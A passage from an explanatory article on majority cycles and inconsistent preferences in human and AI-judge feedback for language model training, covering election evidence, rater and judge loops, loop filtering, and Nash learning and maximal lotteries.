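The theorems are also of little use for lists of ordinary length. For three raters, equal weights and about 100 responses, Liu and colleagues' upper bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner is far above 1, so it rules nothing out. The classical table is more informative for short lists.

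Under the Luce model, majorities cycle only because few people are asked. A rater prefers A to B with probability equal to A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. In the whole population of possible raters, the response with the higher weight wins every comparison, so there are no cycles, and a reward model can represent the population's average preferences perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will very probably fail to capture human preferences, but their theorem establishes this for the majorities on a small panel and doesn't show that the population has cyclic preferences.

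### What 253 elections show

The largest body of evidence on real preferences comes from elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys of about 424,000 people to study 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries. The surveys come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a research programme that asks voters similar questions after national elections.

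Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, with equal ratings as ties and unrated options in last place. Nakamura's theorem requires that no individual's preferences form a loop, and rankings made this way can't. One option beat another if more respondents ranked it above the other than below.

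A cycle prevented a winner in one presidential election, Peru in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. Barbaro and Kurella also checked all 8,099 groups of three options for cycles below the winner and found five (0.06%). Random rankings in a large electorate would have produced about 710.

A survey reaches only a sample of voters, so the researchers tested how easily a different sample could have changed the result. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. This technique, called the bootstrap, imitates repeating the survey. In 198 parliamentary elections and 34 presidential elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle that prevented a winner.

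The Peruvian presidential election had such a cycle in 26% of the new samples. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo won in 97% of them. But weights were available for only some elections, and for Croatia in 2007, weighting raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11%.

Ratings are also imprecise, so in a second test the researchers added a random number between -1.1 and 1.1 to every rating. This breaks ties and can reverse close preferences. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the repetitions.

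A study of much the same data seems to disagree. In *The Core of the Party System*, Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) tested whether each party in 196 surveys was undefeated and whether it was a strict Condorcet winner. Every survey had at least one party they couldn't rule out as undefeated. But in 113 surveys they could rule out every party as a strict winner, which left 83 with a possible one. In the published version, Kalandrakis and Desai (2025) estimate that 13.8% of surveys have a strict winner, with an upper bound of 42.3%.

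Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams treat indifferent voters. In the Netherlands in 2017, 342 of 938 respondents preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD, 327 preferred the VVD, and the rest rated them equally. Barbaro and Kurella count this as a win for D66. Desai and Kalandrakis measure support as a share of the whole electorate, so D66's 36% falls well short of a majority. The VVD also falls short, which leaves D66 undefeated.

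Whether to count indifferent people also changed the limit for a four-rater panel with a tie button. Counting them makes it harder for an option to be a strict winner and easier for it to be unbeaten. Desai and Kalandrakis's finding that an undefeated party always exists is therefore less surprising than it sounds. Barbaro and Kurella's result is stronger because they found almost no cycles even when they ignored indifferent voters. Neither study found a national electorate that clearly had no unbeaten option.

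### Why voters rarely form cycles

Voters' preferences have a structure that random rankings lack. The best-known form is single-peakedness, which means the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The traditional, balanced and secular responses in the last section were an example with three options, but the result holds for any number.

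Suppose five raters compare explanations of how vaccines work that are 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words long. Each rater has a different favourite length, and likes responses less the further they are in either direction from that length. The 200-word response is the middle rater's favourite. It beats any shorter response because the three raters whose favourites are 200 words or longer prefer it, and it beats any longer response because the three whose favourites are 200 words or shorter prefer it. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, however the raters compare responses on opposite sides of their favourites.

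If the developer removes that response, the preferences among the other four are still single-peaked, so there is a winner among them too. Repeating this produces a complete ranking with no cycles. The same argument applies to 500 responses, so Nakamura's number sets no limit here, because single-peaked raters never produce the profiles that break the guarantee. For nine responses in a fixed order along a line, only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings are single-peaked. Last place must go to a response at one end of the line, second-to-last place to one at either end of what remains, and so on, which gives two options at each of eight steps.

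On a small panel, one rater whose ranking isn't single-peaked can undo the guarantee. Suppose A is a short response, B a medium one and C a long one. One rater ranks them ABC and another BCA, both of which are single-peaked. A third most wants the full explanation but would take a quick answer over a compromise, so their ranking is CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle.

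Real electorates contain many such exceptions. Barbaro and Kurella point out that a large survey includes nearly every possible ranking, and that a cycle is unlikely as long as fewer people rank the middle option last than rank either of the others last. In the Dutch example, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over D66, the VVD and the green party GroenLinks, with D66 in the middle.

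This also explains why close results don't usually lead to cycles. D66 beat the VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by eight. A cycle in which D66 still beat GroenLinks would require reversing both results. A sample with more left-wing voters could put GroenLinks ahead of the VVD, but most of those voters also prefer D66 to the VVD, so D66's lead over the VVD would grow. Only people who rank the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66 help to reverse both results, and they made up about 5% of the sample.

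In Barbaro and Kurella's statistical model, the distance between voters and parties on a single left–right line explains about half of the variation in ratings. The model explains 83% when it also allows for differences between individuals and between elections. They found that three underlying dimensions were enough to describe the ratings in 49% of elections, and two were enough in another 34%.

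With two or more dimensions, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed, though one remains likely for short lists. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters preferred options closer to their own positions in a multidimensional space. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50. With random rankings and a very large panel, the chance is already slightly below 59% with eight options.

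### Do model responses resemble political parties?

Raters who differ only about length, formality or caution may have roughly single-peaked preferences. On many prompts, raters also share a standard of quality, unlike voters in party politics. For example, nearly everyone prefers working code to broken code.

The Mallows model describes raters who share such a standard but apply it imperfectly. It assumes one true ranking, and a rater's ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring responses it takes to turn it into the true one. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note that the top option in the true ranking becomes almost certain to be the Condorcet winner as the number of voters grows.

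InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all their disagreement followed the Mallows model, three raters ranking three responses would produce a cycle about 0.7% of the time, an eighth of the rate for random rankings.

But the same level of agreement could have another cause. Suppose raters agree completely on 45% of prompts and rank the responses at random on the other 55%. They would still agree about 73% of the time, but 3.1% of all prompts would produce a cycle, all of them among the prompts ranked at random. An average agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how often cycles occur, and a developer needs separate figures for different kinds of prompt.

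Responses of nearly equal quality are the most likely to produce random-looking rankings, but a wrong choice among them also does the least harm. Cycles matter more when raters care strongly and disagree on several dimensions, as they might about advice on a family conflict. Election surveys are a more reasonable guide to such prompts than random rankings, but they cover electorates with well-known parties, most of which have had decades to settle into familiar divisions. In the crowdsourced judgements of search results, where nobody votes by party, 4% of groups of three formed cycles, compared with 0.06% in elections.

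The set of candidates also differs between elections and language models. Desai and Kalandrakis give an example with five voters and four parties on a two-dimensional map. One party beats the other three, but a majority would prefer a point on the map where no party stands. Nobody can vote for that point in the election, but a language model might be able to write the corresponding response, which would beat the previous winner if added to the candidates. The evidence from elections, with at most nine options, therefore supports optimism about finding a best option in short, fixed lists much more than among everything a model could write.

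### How a small panel creates or hides a cycle

Barbaro and Kurella's surveys averaged well over a thousand respondents, while a prompt in a feedback dataset often has fewer than ten raters. A panel that small can show a cycle that doesn't exist in the wider population, or miss one that does.

Suppose that in one population, 60% of people rank three responses ABC, 20% rank them BCA and 20% rank them CAB. A is the Condorcet winner, so there is no cycle. In a second population, a third of people hold each ranking, and the majorities form a cycle. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel from each population produces a cycle.

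| Raters on the panel | Population with no cycle | Population with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 37% |
| 11 | 22% | 63% |
| 25 | 15% | 88% |
| 101 | 2% | over 99% |

With three raters, the panel shows a clear winner 78% of the time in the second population, despite that population's cycle, and shows a cycle 14% of the time in the first. If a developer considered the two populations equally likely beforehand, seeing a cycle on a three-rater panel should raise the probability of the cyclic one only from 50% to 61%.

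For the first population, false alarms become more common as the panel grows from three raters to 11, because most raters in a small panel often share the same ranking, which prevents a cycle. The population's 60% majority shows up reliably only in larger panels.

Asking more people on every prompt would be expensive, so a developer could start with a small panel and recruit more raters only for prompts where the first votes are close or form a cycle. This would catch most false alarms but still miss cycles on prompts where the first few raters happened to agree.

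## Raters who contradict themselves: people and AI judges

In Condorcet's cycle, every rater is consistent and the contradiction appears only in the combined vote. But a single rater can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nakamura's theorem assumes that no rater does this and that each rater's preferences stay the same while the developer collects them. Both assumptions can fail, for people and for the AI judges that often replace them.

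### What one loop does to a panel

Suppose a single rater prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response loses to another, so none is best. A consistent rater working alone can choose a best response from any finite number. If all ten raters on a panel share the same loop, every comparison is decided ten to zero, so each response still loses to another even if a win requires a unanimous vote.

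A high threshold still helps when only some raters have the loop. A looping rater supports all three comparisons in the loop, while a consistent rater supports at most two. If $k$ of ten raters have the loop, the three comparisons therefore receive at most $20+k$ votes in total. A rule that requires $q$ votes per comparison needs $3q$ votes to complete the loop, so the loop cannot form when $3q > 20+k$.

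| Votes needed per comparison | Votes needed for the whole loop | Looping raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 1 |
| 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 9 | 27 | 7 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 |

With ten raters, a seven-vote rule normally prevents a loop among three responses, but one looping rater can break this guarantee. If the other nine divide equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, six of them prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. A looping rater who holds all three preferences brings each to seven votes.

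### A favourite is enough

Kumabe and Mihara prove a version of the theorem that allows some loops. They assume only that each rater has a favourite, meaning a response such that the rater prefers no other response in the set to it. An unbeaten response then exists for every profile if and only if there are fewer responses than the Nakamura number, which is the same limit as before.

For example, a rater might prefer A to everything else but also prefer B to C, C to D, and D to B. Even if all ten raters on a panel have a loop like this below their favourite, an eight-vote rule still guarantees a best option among four responses, because the earlier argument for that rule uses only the raters' first choices. The limit can't be higher than in the original theorem, because the rotated rankings that break the guarantee each have a favourite too.

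The weaker assumption applies only to the set of responses that the raters judged. If the developer later discards A because of a factual error, the rater in the example has no favourite among B, C and D. A rater without loops has a favourite in every finite subset, and so still has one after the developer discards some responses.

This version suits tasks in which raters only pick the best response. Kumabe and Mihara describe a vote in which the organiser asks everyone, for each option, whether they consider another option in the set better, and rejects the option if a winning coalition says yes. This applies the stricter standard from earlier, so if the set has fewer options than the Nakamura number, at least one is never rejected.

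A rater who picks a single favourite from a list has in effect answered all of these questions, so the developer doesn't have to guess how anyone ranked the rest. In the earlier example, ten raters' first choices split four, three and three among A, B and C. An eight-vote rule rejects only D. A simple majority rule rejects all four responses, even if the raters' full rankings would have made one of them a Condorcet winner.

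Kumabe and Mihara concede that the case for rejecting an option without agreeing on a replacement is fairly weak. They find it most plausible in a popularity contest, such as three experts choosing the year's best economics articles, where each could have a different favourite. Collecting good examples for training resembles such a contest. The case is weaker when the model has to give everyone the same answer.

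### Are people's loops real?

Amos Tversky looked for loops in individual people's choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Participants chose between pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose slightly at each step. People tended to take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series, because the odds were hard to tell apart. They tended to take the safer gamble when the pair came from opposite ends, where the difference in odds was obvious. These choices form a loop. Tversky had selected eight of 18 students because their answers in a trial session suggested this pattern, so the experiment shows that such loops can occur but not that they are common.

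A rater could similarly prefer a 300-word response to a 200-word one, and a 400-word response to the 300-word one, because the longer response is more detailed. If the same rater prefers 200 words to 400 because 400 seems too long, the three preferences form a loop.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober dispute the usual reading of such results. People's choices vary between occasions, so researchers typically ask the same question many times and record which option a person chooses more often. A loop in those majorities may come from someone who is consistent at every moment but changes their mind. A person who holds the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, which is the same loop that Condorcet's panel produces.

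Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether any mix of consistent rankings could explain a person's choices. For three options, such a mix must satisfy

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2$$

because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The changeable person just meets the limit. Someone who made each of these choices 80% of the time would exceed it, with a total of 2.4, and no mix of rankings could account for that. In an experiment with gambles like Tversky's, nearly all participants' choices fitted a mix.

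Psychologists distinguish raters whose preferences really are circular from raters who change rankings between questions, because the difference determines whether people are irrational. It matters less to a developer who asks for each comparison once, because both kinds of rater can report the same loop, and in both cases the theorem's assumption fails.

### How stable raters' answers are

More recent work on AI feedback has tested whether people give the same answer twice, or even remember what they chose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded answers don't reflect a settled preference. In one dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

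In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, also out of 100. In three pairs of prompts, both prompts made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and the reworded version 0. The 17% is a rough figure because there were only three pairs and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent.

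Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how removing less consistent raters affects majority decisions. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

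An appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels from only the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 prompts. Drawing from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Someone who considers one privacy prompt harmless and another dangerous counts as inconsistent because their ratings are spread widely, although those opinions are compatible. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter removes lenient raters as well as erratic ones. The result shows that the choice of raters can change a majority, but not that the new majority is more accurate.

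These ratings don't reveal loops either, because a rater who gives every response a number has ranked them, possibly with ties. A loop can appear only if the numbers change between comparisons.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty people each made 20 choices between two AI responses. After four of those choices, the page asking for their reasons showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 trials, the participant did not object, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected explanation as specific and accurate.

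Participants who didn't object to a swap hadn't necessarily changed their minds. The page showed only one response, so they had nothing to compare it with. Some gave reasons that matched their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Wu's experiment doesn't measure how often people would choose differently if asked again. The study described earlier, in which people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, is more direct evidence on that.

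Unstable answers do the most harm when the responses are closely matched. Wu also deliberately reversed some labels in the data used to train reward models. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when they came from the closest comparisons, but left it largely intact when they came from the clearest ones. Reversing a random 10% lowered one model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice the errors.

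### When the list changes the preference

A rater's preference between two responses can also depend on the other responses on the list. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this with consumer products in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). When they added an option that was clearly worse than one of the two originals but not clearly worse than the other, more people chose the original that was clearly better than the new option. By analogy, adding a clumsy detailed response might lead more raters to prefer a good detailed response over a brief one.

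The effect may be weaker for text. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect was fairly reliable when a few numbers described each product, but usually disappeared when people saw or tried the products. Reading a response is more like trying a product than comparing its specifications. No published study seems to have tested this with model responses.

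If raters' preferences depend on the list they see, a developer can't assume that votes on separate pairs show what raters would choose from the full set. A rater might judge one pair by accuracy and the next by tone, and those answers could form a loop that would not appear if the rater saw everything at once. Kumabe and Mihara point out that their theorem fits a procedure in which people see the whole list before they form and report their preferences. Each rater then needs a favourite only on that list, and may have a different favourite on another list.

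Raters can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic finding that people may choose one option over another yet rate the second higher. A developer who combines ratings with direct choices could therefore record contradictions that neither method would produce alone.

### How often AI judges form loops

Researchers can ask an AI judge to compare every pair of responses, which is rarely affordable with people. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare ten responses to each problem in two benchmarks. Its preferences contained at least one loop for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH. GPT-4o is now an old model, released in 2024.

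Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested newer judges on sets of four responses. They found loops in 5.0% of sets with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, both released in late 2025. There seem to be no comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026.

The instructions also affect how often an AI judge produces loops. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues told an older model, Qwen3-32B, to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, it produced loops in 2.3% of sets, compared with 6.7% under a detailed prompt that discouraged ties. With the first prompt, it also identified the better response less often, in 77% of comparisons against 86%. Declaring more ties therefore works much like raising a panel's threshold.

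Some loops come from a preference for whichever response appears first. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and always picks the first, its answers form a loop. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes this bias. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) averaged the results from both orders but still found contradictions in 4% to 8% of groups of three with GPT-4-Turbo, and in 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce loops in 25% of groups of three.

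Higher figures sometimes reflect a broader definition of contradiction. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% "non-transitivity" for the model Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses involved in a contradiction, including loops that contain ties. For example, a judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C counts as contradicting itself, even though no response beats A and the judge has no loop in the theorem's sense.

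AI judges can also change their choice. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the other response, nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

### Why longer lists contain more loops

Most of the gap between GPT-4o's 64% and GPT-5.2's 5.0% could come from differences in list length. Three responses form one group of three, four responses form four such groups, and ten form 120. In general, $m$ responses form $m(m-1)(m-2)/6$ groups, and each could contain a loop.

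Suppose a judge's true ranking is ABC, but it reverses each comparison independently with probability $e$. A loop appears if the judge reverses only the comparison between A and C, or if it reverses the other two and gets that one right. The probability is

$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)$$

so a judge with a 10% error rate produces a loop in 9% of groups of three. With ten responses, that is an average of 10.8 loops per list.

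The table extends the calculation to whole lists. It also shows how often no response wins all its comparisons, which matters more to a developer who wants only the best one.

| Responses | Groups of three | Some loop, 2% errors | No best response, 2% errors | Some loop, 10% errors | No best response, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 4% | 25% | 18% |
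| 6 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 63% | 34% |
| 10 | 120 | 52% | 15% | 98% | 56% |

In this model, error rates of 1.7% to 2.9% would produce loops in 5.0% to 8.2% of four-response sets, and rates of 1.3% to 2.8% would produce them in 38% to 64% of ten-response sets. The published figures are therefore compatible with GPT-4o and the newer judges being about equally consistent, although the tasks differed and the calculation ignores ties.

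Real judges probably make more errors than these rates suggest, because a mistake creates a loop only if it conflicts with the judge's other answers. Most mistakes are likely to involve responses of similar quality, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives another ranking without a loop.

The table also shows that counting loops exaggerates how often there is no best response. With ten responses and a 2% error rate, about half of all lists contain a loop, but 85% still have a clear winner.

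### Filtering loops out as noise

If loops are random errors around one true ranking, removing them should improve the data. One finding by Xu and colleagues supports the idea that loops are random errors, because such errors would be most common in close comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when comparing models of similar quality as when comparing models far apart in quality.

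Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove loops by putting the responses in an order that agrees with as many of the judge's comparisons as possible. Finding the best such order can take very long, so they use a shortcut:

1. Put any response that loses to no other at the front, and any that beats no other at the back.
2. If neither kind exists, choose the response with the most wins minus losses and put it next from the front.
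3. Remove the placed response from consideration and repeat.
4. Discard every comparison that contradicts the final order, then score each response by its remaining wins minus losses.

A language model trained with these scores reached 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6% for one trained with simple win rates. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the improvement is small.

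Hu and colleagues added up the votes of three small AI judges, then removed loops in a similar way, to select one of ten responses to each problem. Across five benchmarks, the selected response succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.9% without removing loops. Asking one larger judge to pick the best response from the whole list avoided loops but did worse, at 52.2%. Having the same judge compare responses in pairs raised the success rate to 53.1%, and removing its loops raised it to 55.0%.

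Yu and colleagues cleaned the data used to train a judge by discarding about a fifth of the comparisons. The share of responses involved in the judge's contradictions fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

When the three comparisons in a loop have equal support, the methods of Hu and colleagues and of Liu, Zhang and colleagues must break the loop arbitrarily. Discarding any one comparison leaves a clear order, but each choice puts a different response on top. Yu and colleagues' method treats the three responses as tied, as simple win rates would. When several judges' preferences are pooled, disagreement between them can produce Condorcet's cycle even if each judge is consistent. A filter that treats this cycle as noise hides a real disagreement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard valid preferences when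 loops are genuine.

### Several orderings in one judge

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single AI judge can contain several coherent rankings and use different ones at different times. Regenwetter and colleagues offer a similar explanation for people. A language model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, so it might well reproduce more than one point of view.

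Researchers asked seven open models to choose between the two items in every possible pair from a set of 50, in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers repeated each question with different wordings and with the two items in both orders.

If a judge has one ranking and independent random noise, and it usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C at least as often as the more frequent of those two preferences. For example, if it prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than one noisy ranking could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, even when they held the wording and order fixed. However,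 a judge can break the rule without contradicting itself. If the judge in the example preferred A to C only 60% of the time, that would be a violation, but its usual preferences wouldn't form a loop.

The researchers then fitted a model that allowed up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. It generally predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to use nearly five rankings and Qwen 3.6 35B nearly three. Gemma 4 31B used one on those dilemmas but about three on jokes.

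Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, but its true rank is 19th. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion. In some tasks, the choices failed the test for a single noisy ranking but the fit still produced only one ranking, so a mixture doesn't explain every violation. The researchers also note that correlated errors across comparisons could look like separate rankings.

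Repeating the questions helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a developer asks about each pair many times, in both orders, and takes the majority answer. If the judge has one ranking and makes random errors less than half the time, the errors average out and the loops disappear. If the judge switches equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, its answers form a loop a third of the time when it is asked about each pair once, and its majority answers almost always form a loop when it is asked many times.

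In the second case, the judge is effectively a panel, so the supermajority rule from earlier applies to its repeated answers. With $m$ responses, the developer can place one above another only if the judge prefers it more than $(m-1)/m$ of the time. That threshold is two thirds for three responses and 90% for ten. No mix of consistent rankings can then produce a loop, if the developer repeats each question often enough to estimate the shares accurately.

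## Training without a single best response: Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Limiting the number of responses, raising the voting threshold and filtering out loops are all ways to get one response that no other beats. A developer can instead train the model to choose among several responses, each with its own probability. For any finite number of responses, there is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average, whatever the raters prefer.

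### A game between two copies of a model

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game. Two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the response that people prefer. A copy's score is the share of people who would choose its response over the other's, so the two scores add up to one. The goal is the strategy that does best against its toughest opponent:

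$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two copies' strategies, meaning how likely each copy is to give each response. $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each player in such a game has a mix of moves that guarantees at least a certain average score against any opponent, and that the two guaranteed scores add up to the total at stake. Both copies have the same options, so each can guarantee one half. When both play such a mix, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of mixes is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies when the number of possible responses is finite, as it is when their length is capped.

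A developer can't list all those texts, so training approximates the solution:

1. Train a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle.
2. Draw one response from the current model and one from a rival version of it.
3. Make the current model's response more likely if the preference model favours it, and less likely if not.
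4. Repeat with new prompts and an updated rival.

If the rival is the latest version of the model, training can go in circles, moving from A to the response that beats A, then to the one that beats that, and so on. The average of all the versions still approaches the solution, but storing and running every past version of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute. Munos and colleagues therefore use a blend of the current model and the starting model as the rival. They prove that the latest version then converges without averaging, although to a solution that depends on the starting model.

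### Solving the three-response cycle

Suppose majorities prefer A to B by a margin $a$, B to C by a margin $b$, and C to A by a margin $c$. A split of 65% to 35% is a margin of 0.30. In a cycle, the best mix ties on average with each of the three responses, which gives three equations:

$$c\,p_C=a\,p_B,\qquad a\,p_A=b\,p_C,\qquad b\,p_B=c\,p_A$$

The solution is to give A, B and C in the proportions $b:c:a$, so that each response appears in proportion to the margin between the other two. If B beats C easily, an opponent gains a lot by answering C with B, so the model has to give A more often to counter B.

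In a population where 40% of people rank the responses ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, the margins are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. The model therefore gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. An opponent that always gives A ties when the model also gives A, which counts as 50%. When the model gives B, 65% of people prefer A, and when it gives C, 40% do, so the opponent's average score is exactly 50%.

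The probabilities don't measure popularity. B is the favourite of 35% of people but appears only 20% of the time. In the earlier example with 23 voters, where three voting rules produced three different winners, the head-to-head margins are one, three and seven votes, so the model would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%.

### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the game has a solution that always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. That response is the Condorcet winner, and the game has no other solution. In the earlier example where D beats three responses that form a cycle, the model always gives D.

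If all raters give strict rankings, an unbeaten response is a solution by itself, because no opponent can score more than half against it. If every response loses to another, no single response is a solution and the model has to randomise. By Nakamura's theorem, the smallest number of responses at which this can happen is the Nakamura number for simple majority. The method still works with more responses.

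When there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the model must use at least three responses. If it used only two, an opponent could give whichever of the two the majority prefers and score more than half. Liu and colleagues also prove that every response the model uses belongs to the Condorcet winning set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. The model may not use every member of that group. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the model gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

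How often a model would randomise depends on how often a Condorcet winner is missing. Liu and colleagues expect that there will usually be no winner because, under their assumptions, the chance of one falls towards zero as responses are added. Nearly every short list in the election surveys had a winner, which suggests that randomising would be rare on such lists.

### The same solution in voting theory

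In voting theory, Germain Kreweras described this mix in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and it is now called a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning has the same solution, provided that people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. Developers need to shuffle the order of the responses, because indifferent raters who tend to pick the first one would break this assumption.

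Maximal lotteries avoid two problems from earlier sections. Adding a paraphrase of A to an evenly balanced cycle made C the highest-scoring response under a reward model. In a maximal lottery, A and its paraphrase share A's original probability of one third, and B and C keep one third each. In the knockout where D won although all three raters preferred C to D, the lottery assigns a probability of one third to each of A, B and C, and zero to D.

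They can also make a response less likely because people rank it higher, a flaw that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* lists as a failure of monotonicity. Suppose 35% of people rank three responses ABC, 30% BCA, 25% CAB and 10% CBA. The lottery gives A 37.5% of the time. If the last group moves A above B, changing its ranking to CAB, A's share falls to 30%. A's larger lead over B makes B weaker against A, so the lottery shifts toward C, which beats A.

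### From three words to models with eight billion parameters

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to name its favourite colour from red, blue and green, and trained it on 2,048 comparisons drawn from a made-up population, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the first population, three of five people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red has the highest Borda score. The model trained with a reward model almost always answered red, and the one trained by self-play almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, both models answered blue.

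In the second population, the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle. Self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time, while training with a reward model settled on green, an arbitrary choice.

The setting made the task easy. The researchers computed the vote shares from the dataset, so self-play didn't require a learned preference model. They also made 10% of each training batch an even mix of the three colours, so all three kept appearing in training. The experiment confirms that training can reach the predicted mix of three known answers, but it provides little evidence about long responses.

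Tests on larger models measure quality instead. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 with Direct Nash Optimization, which approximates the Nash solution. After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, rated the training responses and wrote some of them, so part of the gain may come from imitating its style.

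Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are not evidence about cycles. The training pairs came from single scores, from 0 to 6, that GPT-4o gave each response, so the pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle. The theoretical guarantee applies to the average of all the versions produced during training, but the researchers tested the versions one at a time. They also set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, which would hide any mix of answers the models had learned.

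Pásztor and colleagues came closer by building a preference model from five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and its preferences did contain cycles. This preference model preferred the Nash-trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to the reward-trained version 61% of the time. No one seems to have published a test of whether a model of eight billion parameters or more gives responses in the predicted proportions when people's preferences form a cycle.

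### Other ways to answer a cycle

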